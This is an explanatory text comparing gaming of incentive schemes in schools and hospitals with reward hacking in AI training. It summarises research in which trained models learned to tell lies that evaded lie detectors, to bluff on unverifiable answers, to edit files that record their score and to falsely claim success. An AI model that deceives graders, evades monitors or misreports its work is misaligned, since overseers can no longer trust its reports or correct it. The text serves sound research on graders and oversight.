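Falsification is harder to find, because the person responsible is trying to make the record look normal. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on standardised tests, for example by changing pupils' answers. They combined two signs of cheating, which were a jump in a class's scores that reversed the next year and an unlikely pattern of answers, such as an identical block of answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

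Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because careful cheating would leave less of a pattern. When Chicago retested some classes under closer supervision in 2002, scores fell sharply in those the method had marked as suspicious. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns mostly kept their gains.

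To find any of this, Jacob and Levitt needed each pupil's answer to each question and results from the following year; a school's average score would not have been enough. An organisation that pays for a total should therefore keep the detailed records behind it.

Li and Evans distinguish misrepresentation, which is deliberately manipulating data, from gaming, which is deliberately manipulating behaviour. Altering test answers is misrepresentation, while turning away a risky patient is gaming. Both were common in the papers they reviewed but less prominent in their interviews, perhaps because people are reluctant to admit fraud to an interviewer.

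### Graders in model training

A language model in training doesn't usually record its own score. The developer's program does, and the model has no access to the records. (An agent that can edit files may be an exception, if those files include the tests that score it.) But the model does write the response, which is often all the grader sees. If the model claims that it checked a calculation and the grader gives credit for the claim, training rewards the claim whether or not the model did the check. A grader that repeats the calculation avoids this problem.

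Human raters can judge tone and usefulness, but they miss errors they lack the time or knowledge to find. A confident mistake may therefore score higher than an honest expression of doubt. A reward model trained on the raters' choices tends to repeat their oversights and add errors of its own.

Developers also use judging models, which read each response and score it according to written instructions. A judging model is cheap enough to score far more responses than people could, and fatigue doesn't affect its scores. But surface features, such as the refusal wording discussed earlier, can mislead it, and a judge built from the same model as the policy may make the same mistakes.

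A detector can use evidence that isn't in the response. Some detectors estimate whether an answer is a lie from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in 2025 that such detectors could catch 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest ones. A human rater would miss many of those lies, so a detector is an attractive grader for honesty. But training could teach the model to pass the detector instead of telling the truth.

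### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which of these happens. Its dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted the background facts. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

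The experiment simulated cheap raters, who preferred lies they didn't recognise, and expensive raters, who could tell a lie from the truth. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on 5% of the examples and used it to decide which of the remaining answers an expensive rater would review. A truthful answer earned 1, a lie the detector missed earned 2, and a lie it caught earned −1. The labels were partly random, so an undetected lie was preferred to the truth about 73% of the time.

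If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is less than the 1 it would earn by telling the truth whenever t is above one third. Even a poor detector should therefore make indiscriminate lying unprofitable. But a model that told only the lies the detector misses could earn 2 every time, however few of them there were.

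Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with two methods. The first, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is a version of the training loop described earlier, with scores from a reward model trained on the labelled pairs. The second, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, without having it generate answers. The table gives results for three of the trained models on 100 prompts.

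| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in training | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honesty to deception was abrupt. Once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive. Lying indiscriminately wouldn't have increased the model's reward at that level of detection, so training must have favoured the lies that the detector missed. A surgeon who can tell which patients the risk formula misjudges could exploit its errors in the same way.

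With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO doesn't have the model generate and test answers during training, so the model has less opportunity to learn which lies score well. But DPO usually produces a weaker model than methods like GRPO, so a developer may have to give up some performance for this protection.

A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the one it started from, also helped. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased, but about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught 91% of lies. It could keep the model honest only because Llama's developers had already trained the starting model to be fairly honest.

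The detectors that caught 68% and 91% of lies differed mainly in where Cundy and Gleave set the cut-off. At the 68% setting, the detector wrongly flagged about one truthful answer in 1,000, and at the 91% setting, about one in 100. Every false alarm sends an expensive rater to review an honest answer, so a developer who wants to save money has a reason to choose the 68% setting, which is more dangerous.

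The difference between 8% and 93% is far too large to come from measurement error, but the 8% is less certain. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so some of the answers counted as deceptive may have been the judge's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave also used only one dataset and did not measure how useful the answers were. The detector read every response through the original model's activations, so the results may not carry over to a detector that uses the activations of the model being trained.

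They think the model trained with a detector that caught about 90% of lies stayed honest because the reward model didn't pick up on the few lies the detector missed. When they used a more powerful reward model at the same level of detection, deception generally increased. This is a little worrying, because a developer could improve one part of the grader and get a less honest model. They found no clear trend with size among models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are all small compared with leading systems.

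### Training on a detector or keeping it for checking

The main argument for training on a detector is that it can change how the model behaves. A developer who uses the detector only for checking may learn that the model lies but still needs another way to stop it. Cundy and Gleave show that training can work when the detector is good enough, and they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who used a similar detector to make a model less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Training on a detector can also save money because, as long as the model doesn't adapt to the detector, the developer needs fewer expensive labels than if it assigned expensive raters at random.

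The argument for keeping the detector out of training is that a failed attempt at training can also make the detector unreliable. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers and a detector catches 80% of those lies. The detector flags 8% of the answers, and the developer knows there is a problem. Then suppose training against the detector goes wrong, so that the model lies in 90% of its answers and the detector catches only 2% of those lies. The detector now flags 1.8% of the answers, so the model appears to lie less than a quarter as often as before.

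The detector may still have some value even then. In the GRPO run that produced 93% lies, nearly all the answers scored below the detector's cut-off, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower cut-off could have caught many of these lies, though with more false alarms. But a developer who saw hardly any flags would have little reason to lower it.

On this evidence, a developer should probably keep its best detector out of training. Cundy and Gleave advise anyone who does train on a lie detector to use one that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, and a strong KL penalty towards an honest model. Developers of leading models have reasons not to follow the last two recommendations. Training on a model's own answers, which involves more exploration, usually works better, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using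 ever smaller KL penalties.

They also recommend a held-out monitor, such as a second detector used only for checking. But if both detectors were trained on the same examples, they will probably miss many of the same lies, just as two auditors who read the same injury log will both miss an injury that is missing from the log.

Developers also have to decide whether graders should see a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Rewarding a model for a clean-looking chain of thought can make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought in training. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, penalised malicious reasoning. OpenAI's choice makes more sense if the developer wants to use the reasoning as evidence about the model.

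A detector can influence a model even when it is not part of the reward. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one the detector flags least, it has selected for low detector scores and perhaps also for honesty. Choosing among ten versions exerts far less pressure than thousands of training updates, but the pressure grows with every version the developer rejects.

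## Predicting what a reward will teach

Training can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces, so the result depends on what the model could do at the start and what it got better at along the way. Staff whose bonus changes, by contrast, can work out what pays best and change their behaviour the next day. Comparing how much reward each behaviour would get is still the natural way to predict what a reward will teach, but a training run can end far from the behaviour that gets the most.

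*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) recalls a simple failure of this kind. Software agents earned a reward for keeping their simulated needs satisfied. They could solve a task, which would have earned the most, or use an easy action that reset their needs. They learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task. An automatic search for a better reward, run without the reset, didn't fix this. When the researchers added a reset with no penalty and retrained an agent on the reward the search had found, the agent did worse than one trained on the task alone.

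### A claim that no test can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried to predict before training whether a reward would teach a model to bluff. In their main example, a model reads a short program and judges whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run the program to confirm this. The checker can't confirm the answer "correct", because passing tests doesn't prove that a program is right. The reward is therefore b for any answer of "correct", r for "buggy" with an input that the checker accepts, and zero for "buggy" with an input that it rejects.

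When the program does have a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the model finds a working input. If that happens with probability p, attempts earn pr on average and beat the bluff when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The left-hand side is the relative reward for honesty. Before training, one model in the study, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. With b at 0.3, r would have to be above about 0.41 for the inequality to hold. This is the same comparison as the cut-off for abstaining, except that the safe option is now the dishonest one.

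If eight sampled answers to a buggy program include both bluffs and attempts, the update on average favours whichever kind earns more. If all eight are bluffs, they all earn the same reward, b, and the update leaves the model unchanged, so a model that has stopped making attempts may never start again.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles in which the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. An answer of "it doesn't follow" had to include a complete list of what did follow, which a checker could verify, but "it follows" earned b even without a proof. They could have required a proof but deliberately left this loophole to imitate code. The puzzles needed proofs two or three steps deep, and two of the four puzzle conditions began with extra training that rewarded only verified answers, which raised p. Two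 other conditions used code, and the last used school mathematics, where "I don't know" was always rewarded.

The table shows the relative reward at which runs collapsed or survived. A run survived if, at its last test, the model gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the cases where the answer with a guaranteed reward was wrong, and collapsed if the model did so in 20% or fewer.

| Condition | p before training | Highest relative pay at which every run collapsed | Lowest relative pay above that at which every run survived |
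|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step puzzles, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step puzzles, extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coding model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with relative pay above 1 ended in collapse. That is impressive for a rule with no fitted constants, but most of the figures in the last two columns rest on a single run. Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee that most verdicts are honest. At a relative pay of 1.25, the two code models ended with honest verdicts on only 39% and 49% of the buggy programs.

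The threshold also depends on the training algorithm, which wouldn't matter to a worker simply comparing two payments. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the average score of each group of answers, as in the loop described earlier. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, and they calculate that this would lower the r needed on the two-step puzzles from about 1.3 times b to b.

### Equal pay, with and without a check

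To test whether starting payoffs are enough to predict the outcome, Bottman and Oblomkov built a second reward called the lottery. It gave r at random, regardless of whether an attempt was valid, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At the start of training, attempts therefore received the same average reward from the lottery as from the checker, but only the checker gave more reward to better attempts.

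On the two-step puzzles with a relative pay of 0.95, all four runs under the checker drifted towards bluffing, then recovered and ended with 68% to 85% honest verdicts. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. Under the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the relative pay above 1 before attempts died out. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out. Across nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

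Valid attempts rose by 12 points in the checked runs. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that about one point of this rise came from the model giving up on puzzles it usually failed, and the rest from real improvement.

Close to the threshold, a run's survival depends on chance. At a relative reward of 0.93, one checked run survived and another didn't, though they looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov could therefore predict only the odds. Before running the three-step puzzles at 0.92, they recorded a 4% to 13% chance of survival for each checked run, and none of the three survived. The simple threshold would have predicted that too, so a better test was their forecast that the checked runs would still stay more honest than the lottery runs. They did, ending at 20% to 47%, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

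The models that collapsed still encoded the right answer in their activations. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to distinguish puzzles whose conclusion followed from those whose conclusion didn't. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time in models that had collapsed. But the scores had shifted, so at its original cut-off it classified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion didn't follow as ones whose conclusion did. A developer who used it as a lie detector without adjusting the cut-off would have missed most of the bluffs.

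### Too little reward and too much

Above the threshold, the simple comparison predicts that honesty will rise from the start. In many runs it fell first. Half of the programs in the code training were correct, and on those the model learned to answer "correct", as it should. This lesson carried over to the buggy programs, where the same answer was a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition for an update to make the model more honest:

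$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here κ is the strength of the updates from correct programs relative to the opposing updates from buggy ones, and p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model's answer still varies. Once the model answers "correct" on nearly every correct program, those programs produce hardly any updates, so κ shrinks and honesty can recover. For the code models, the relative reward had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start.

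The next table covers the Qwen coding model. The last column gives the average across the two kinds of program at the end of training, when each kind made up half of the test.

| Relative pay | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
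| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% | 69% |

At 1.25 the share fell to zero by step 30 and was only 1% at step 60, so a developer who stopped there would have seen a complete failure. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the share no longer dipped, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

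The bottom row shows the opposite problem. The reward for finding bugs was so high that the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy. Phi-3.5 did the same to nearly half. Bottman and Oblomkov had used measurements taken before training to estimate a ceiling of about 2.2 on the relative reward for both models. A developer who tracked only the buggy programs would have thought 3 was the best setting, although it left the model less accurate overall than before training. Even the gain at 2 is small enough to be chance, since each row is one run.

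### Paying generously and then cutting

The race suggests a way to train with a low reward. A developer can first give a high reward for verified attempts, so that the model's success rate rises, and then reduce the reward once that rate is above the threshold for the lower reward.

On the two-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps at a relative reward of 3, then cut it to 0.95. Both figures use the original success rate; with the improved rate, the reduced reward was 1.06. The share of honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps, whereas in runs trained at the lower reward from the start it fell as low as 6% before recovering. On the three-step puzzles, three runs that began with the extra training ended at 78% to 82%, compared with 20% to 47% for runs without it. But the extra training lasted 200 steps, so part of the advantage may come from more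 practice.

When the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate didn't rise. After the cut, honesty dropped to 29% but recovered to 83% by the end. This single run suggests that the check in the generous phase mainly prevented the temporary drop and had less effect on the final level of honesty.

A developer's reason for cutting the reward is less clear. On the two-step puzzles, a run that kept the generous reward throughout ended at 100%. The schedule would be useful where a generous reward harms other cases, as it did with code, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested it only on puzzles.

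The experiments also used only small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and short runs of 30 to 200 steps. The bugs were artificial, and the reward left out tests that would have caught them. A developer with a larger model can still use the same procedure of measuring the success rate on fresh examples before and during training.

### How the true score turns down

In the runs above, a designer could write down every payoff, but when the score comes from a reward model, nobody knows in advance which answers it overrates. Researchers have instead measured how the true score changes as training raises the proxy, the reward model's score.

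The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the small ones, and scored the results with the large one. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score followed these curves:

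$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constant α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly it wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest true score at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

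Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher true score, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty made runs settle earlier without raising the true score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings. It fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that a strong penalty kept a model honest if it started out honest.

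Random error in the proxy can't explain these curves on its own. If the proxy were the true score plus ordinary independent noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation that also fits a fall in the true score.

Suppose a reply has room for 12 sentences, each an explanation or a warning. Users value an explanation at 2 and a warning at 1, but the grader's score reverses these values. Training moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, adding two warnings for each explanation. This also helps users until the reply is full. After that, the only way to raise the score is to replace explanations with warnings.

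| Stage | Explanations | Warnings | Proxy score | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply is full | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| End | 0 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Like Skalse and colleagues, Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward as a direction in the space of how often a policy takes each action. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces in that space, which has many dimensions. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training on the proxy raises both at first. When training reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

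The experiments used small artificial worlds, such as grids with a few dozen squares, and randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, so overoptimisation was common but far from inevitable. The rate for language models could be different, because developers don't pick their graders at random.

### Knowing when to stop

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. A developer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its initial rate. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees, so the limit is 60% of the initial rate. Once the reply is full, the gain drops to about 32% of the initial rate, so training stops where the value to users is highest.

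In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it stops training as soon as going further might reduce the reward under any goal within the angle, even if it wouldn't under the real one. If the grader in the example had been right, stopping at the full reply would have lost a sixth of the possible value. The rule also gives no guarantee if the developer's estimate of the angle is too small, and developers can only roughly estimate how often a language model would take each possible action.

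Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far training can go with a given amount of human judgement. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, they find that the gain in true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Collecting more data therefore allows only slightly more optimisation. Ignoring constants, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the maximum gain by about a quarter. The formula fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters. Those experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the answers, so they are less informative about reinforcement learning. The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect the true goal apart from some noise, so it doesn't cover errors that all the raters share.

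The rise and fall also occurs with newer kinds of grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. The score on a separate, harder medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training rubric's score rose to 72%. The published gap between the two scores implies that the test score fell by only about three points. On science questions, the test score fell by 22 points.

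The obvious response is to watch a separate test and stop training when its score starts to fall. *EvalStop* (2026) automates this, and in a simulation 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimised. No one has yet confirmed that figure on real training runs. A developer who uses the same test to stop hundreds of runs also selects for models that score well on it, as happens when a detector is used to choose which version to release.

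*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to far more capable systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes will tend to produce disaster, because a designer can't supply enough information to rule out every bad way of scoring well. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids this and gives good results, much as stopping early does. The proof assumes that maximising an arbitrary goal would usually ruin the world as we know it, so anyone who doubts that has little reason to accept the conclusion.

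### Motives that the reward leaves out

Comparing payoffs can also fail to predict what people do, because money isn't their only motive. Suppose a nurse reports ten hazards a month to protect her colleagues, and the hospital starts paying for reports. If her original motive is unaffected, the money might add three reports. But being paid might make reporting feel like piecework and halve the number she makes for her colleagues' sake, so that the total falls to eight. If the hospital later stops paying and her original motive doesn't recover, the total falls to five. Economists call this crowding out. It differs from the multitask problem, in which paid work takes time from unpaid work, because the payment weakens a motive for doing the paid work itself.

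The effect is hard to predict from the payment formula because it depends on what the work means to the people doing it. It is also hard to recognise. Crowding out could explain the low morale that Li and Evans heard about in Ontario's cancer and kidney services, but so could the paperwork that people complained about.

Models can act against their payoffs too. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), models chose between a small reward for themselves and paying to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task. Uncovering the danger always helped the team, but it benefited the model only if its share of the team's reward was above a calculated threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Claude Opus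 4.8 in 46.3%, although both worked out the payoffs correctly every time.

These payoffs appeared only in the models' instructions, and nobody trained the models on them. Earlier training had presumably made some of them inclined to prevent harm. If a developer trained Fable 5 on its private payoff, the updates would work against that inclination, and little besides a KL penalty would protect it. A reward can therefore displace a model's good habits much more directly than a bonus crowds out a nurse's concern for her colleagues.

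### Loopholes that people know and training finds

Training can exploit a grader's errors that nobody has noticed, because it only needs some of the sampled answers to benefit from them. A surgeon who exploits a weak risk formula, by contrast, has to know which patients it misjudges. In another part of Malenfant's study, an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the team's score. Success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped paying to uncover dangers. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the test, where the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, success fell to zero. Comparing the payoffs of the two intended choices would not have revealed this third choice of relying on the pattern.

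On the other hand, training may take a long time to find a trick that a person could think of and use the same day. Suppose a run samples 800 answers per step. A trick that appears once in 10,000 answers will turn up about every 12 steps, but one that appears once in a million will take about 1,250 steps, longer than any of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judging model, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In two of eight settings the trained model never exploited the bias, possibly because the behaviour was too rare for training to discover. A short run without cheating is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will also be free of it.

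Some loopholes are easy to foresee. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, for example, models that graded their own answers learned to claim success regardless of the truth when audits were rare. But the models first made these false claims by chance, and the reward then amplified them. IBM Research also found more exploitation in more capable models, so a larger model may exploit a loophole that a small one misses.

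Developers have one advantage over anyone designing a bonus, because they can start many runs from identical copies of a model and change only the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery depended on this kind of comparison, which Doran and colleagues did not have when they studied England's family doctors. Repeated runs also show how much the result depends on chance, which matters near a threshold, where a single run could easily mislead.

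### Habits that spread to other tasks

A reward for one task can change behaviour on others. In people this is sometimes welcome, as when hospital physicians seemed to apply what they learned under a bonus scheme to patients it didn't cover. With models, the concern is that one that learns to trick a flawed grader will start to cheat more generally.

IBM Research tested this with four training tasks that contained loopholes. In one, a model could raise its score by editing the file where the score was recorded. Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at others or discovered them sooner. The tendency to exploit loopholes also passed to a second model trained on the first one's answers, which matters because developers often train one model on another's output. *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives no figures, so the size of the effect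 is unclear.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models then cheated in new ways in new settings, and in some cases misbehaved more broadly. One objection is that these models were shown how to cheat, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to discover how by itself and might also receive plenty of training in honest work. Such experiments can show that cheating may spread, but not how often a flawed reward would start it.

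An agent can also pick up cheating from what it reads, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), some agents worked on a problem after seeing a record in which someone's cheating had been accepted, while others started with an empty record. When the same agents then got a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen the cheating cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Starting a new conversation removed most of the effect, but it would not remove a habit that training had built into the model.

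Ordinary performance tests may miss the problem. In the experiments with planted biases, models that exploited the grader got worse at the kind of task they had trained on, but some scored almost as well as before on a general test of conversation. IBM Research found that cheating often grew alongside real improvement at the task, so a developer could see better results and have no reason to check for cheating.

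## Testing whether the reward improved safety

It is best to plan the test of a safety reward before the reward starts, because some evidence is hard to reconstruct later. The main steps are to define the whole population at risk in advance, keep a comparison group, track coverage by difficulty, include a safety measure that the reward does not use, and measure again after the reward changes or ends.

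The Medicare readmission penalties described earlier are a good case for these checks because researchers have argued about them for years. Congress created the scheme in March 2010, and penalties began in October 2012 for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. In its *Mandated report* (2018), MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, found that between 2010 and 2016 the share of patients who returned to hospital within 30 days fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia. The average fall for conditions outside the scheme was 0.7 points. MedPAC concluded that the penalties had contributed to the decline, but it had recommended such penalties in 2008, so it was partly evaluating its own idea.

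### Counting everyone at risk

The scheme counts a return only if the hospital billed both stays as inpatient care. A hospital can also keep a patient "under observation", which it bills as outpatient care. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, point out that these patients are often on the same wards as inpatients. Nearly one in five returns among patients with the penalised conditions don't count because at least one stay was for observation.

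Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues used 8.9 million hospitalisations to calculate readmission rates with and without observation stays (*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, 2022). The table compares 2009 and early 2010 with the years after penalties began.

| Stays counted | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient only | 22.14% to 20.65% | 18.24% to 17.11% | −0.35 points |
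| Inpatient and observation | 23.32% to 22.66% | 18.58% to 17.82% | +0.10 points, could be chance |

Counting observation stays reduced the fall for penalised conditions from 1.48 points to 0.66, which was no longer larger than the fall for the other conditions.

The second of these results depends on including patients whose first stay was for observation. When Sabbatini and colleagues followed only patients whose first stay was inpatient, and counted both inpatient and observation returns, the rate fell by 0.72 points for penalised conditions and 0.42 for the others, so most of the penalised conditions' advantage remained. The advantage disappears when the observation patients are added. Among the other conditions, these patients return less often than inpatients, and their share of stays grew from 14% to 21%. That growth alone would lower the overall return rate for those conditions by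 about 0.4 points.

It is right to include these patients if hospitals would once have admitted them, because only their label has changed. But if hospitals would once have sent them home, the comparison group has become healthier and the penalties may have had a real effect. Bills can't be used to tell these cases apart, because they don't record what a hospital would have done with a patient five years earlier.

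A developer can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a fixed list of prompts before training and recording the outcome of every one, including those that the model refuses or a separate filter blocks. Logs from real use are a poor substitute because people may stop asking questions that the model refuses, and the refusal rate would then fall even if the model hadn't changed.

### A wrong measure without gaming

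Suppose 1,000 patients leave a hospital and 200 of them return within 30 days. If the hospital bills every stay as inpatient, its readmission rate is 20%. The next year the same number return, but auditors have begun to question short admissions, so the hospital bills a random tenth of all stays as observation. Only 900 first stays now count. Those patients return 180 times, but only 162 of these returns are billed as inpatient, so the rate falls to 18% even though nobody tried to influence it and no patient was better off.

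Something like this probably happened across the country. In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (2023), Wright, Parrish and colleagues, largely the same team as Sabbatini and colleagues, looked for a deliberate shift to observation stays in 7.2 million hospitalisations. Observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for the three penalised conditions, and from 4.2% to 5.8% for other conditions that hospitals mostly treat as inpatient care. After the penalties began, it rose 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the penalised conditions, or about half a point over two years. The estimated difference for chronic lung disease, which joined the scheme in 2014, was nearly 0.04 points a month, but it could be due to chance.

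Wright and colleagues conclude that the penalties did not meaningfully shift patients into observation. They think audits and changes in medical care are more likely causes. Medicare's auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, compared with $521 million in readmission penalties in 2022. The auditors were particularly interested in short inpatient stays, whatever the patient's condition.

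They also argue that gaming the measure would not have been profitable. Billing a stay as observation can cut the payment for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000. This argument is weaker than their data, because MedPAC calculates that the penalty for one excess heart failure readmission was almost five times the cost of the original admission. A hospital with an above-average readmission rate could therefore have gained by billing a few return stays as observation.

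A comparison between conditions would also miss a hospital that moved patients of every kind into observation. Another approach is to compare stays just before and just after the 30-day limit. Only returns within the limit can add to a hospital's penalty, but patients who return on day 29 are probably much like those who return on day 31. Wright and colleagues cite a study that found more observation stays just before the limit than just after it, among heart failure patients at hospitals without penalties. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* also compares stays around the limit, and notes that some hospitals may shift patients more than others do. There is therefore good evidence that deliberate shifting wasn't widespread, but it doesn't rule out shifting at some hospitals.

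Another change in the records made the scheme look better. In 2011 Medicare raised the number of diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 25. Patients then appeared sicker, which lowered readmission rates after risk adjustment. Sabbatini and colleagues cite studies that attribute half to two thirds of the early fall in readmissions to this change. Their own analysis used only the first nine diagnoses, so the effect of observation stays is in addition to this one.

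Developers can mislead themselves by changing the filters or the grader during a test. If a company puts a new filter in front of its model halfway through, the filter will block some requests that the model used to refuse, and the model's own refusal rate will fall. Replacing the grader can also change every score. The simplest precaution is to keep the old responses and score them again with the new grader.

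### Choosing a comparison group

Readmissions might have fallen without any penalties, since they fell by a similar amount in Canada, which had no such scheme. Sabbatini and colleagues compared American hospitals in the scheme with exempt ones and found that readmissions for the penalised conditions had fallen by about half a point more at the exempt hospitals. But MedPAC cites a 2017 study that found faster improvement at hospitals in the scheme than at critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Sabbatini's exempt group included critical access hospitals, federal hospitals and hospitals in Maryland, none of which closely match a typical city hospital.

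Patients with other conditions at the same hospitals are a closer match in some ways, but the penalties may affect them too. If a hospital starts planning every patient's discharge more carefully, readmissions will fall in both groups, and the penalties will appear to have done nothing. This is plausible, since the Advancing Quality scheme seems to have affected patients it didn't cover.

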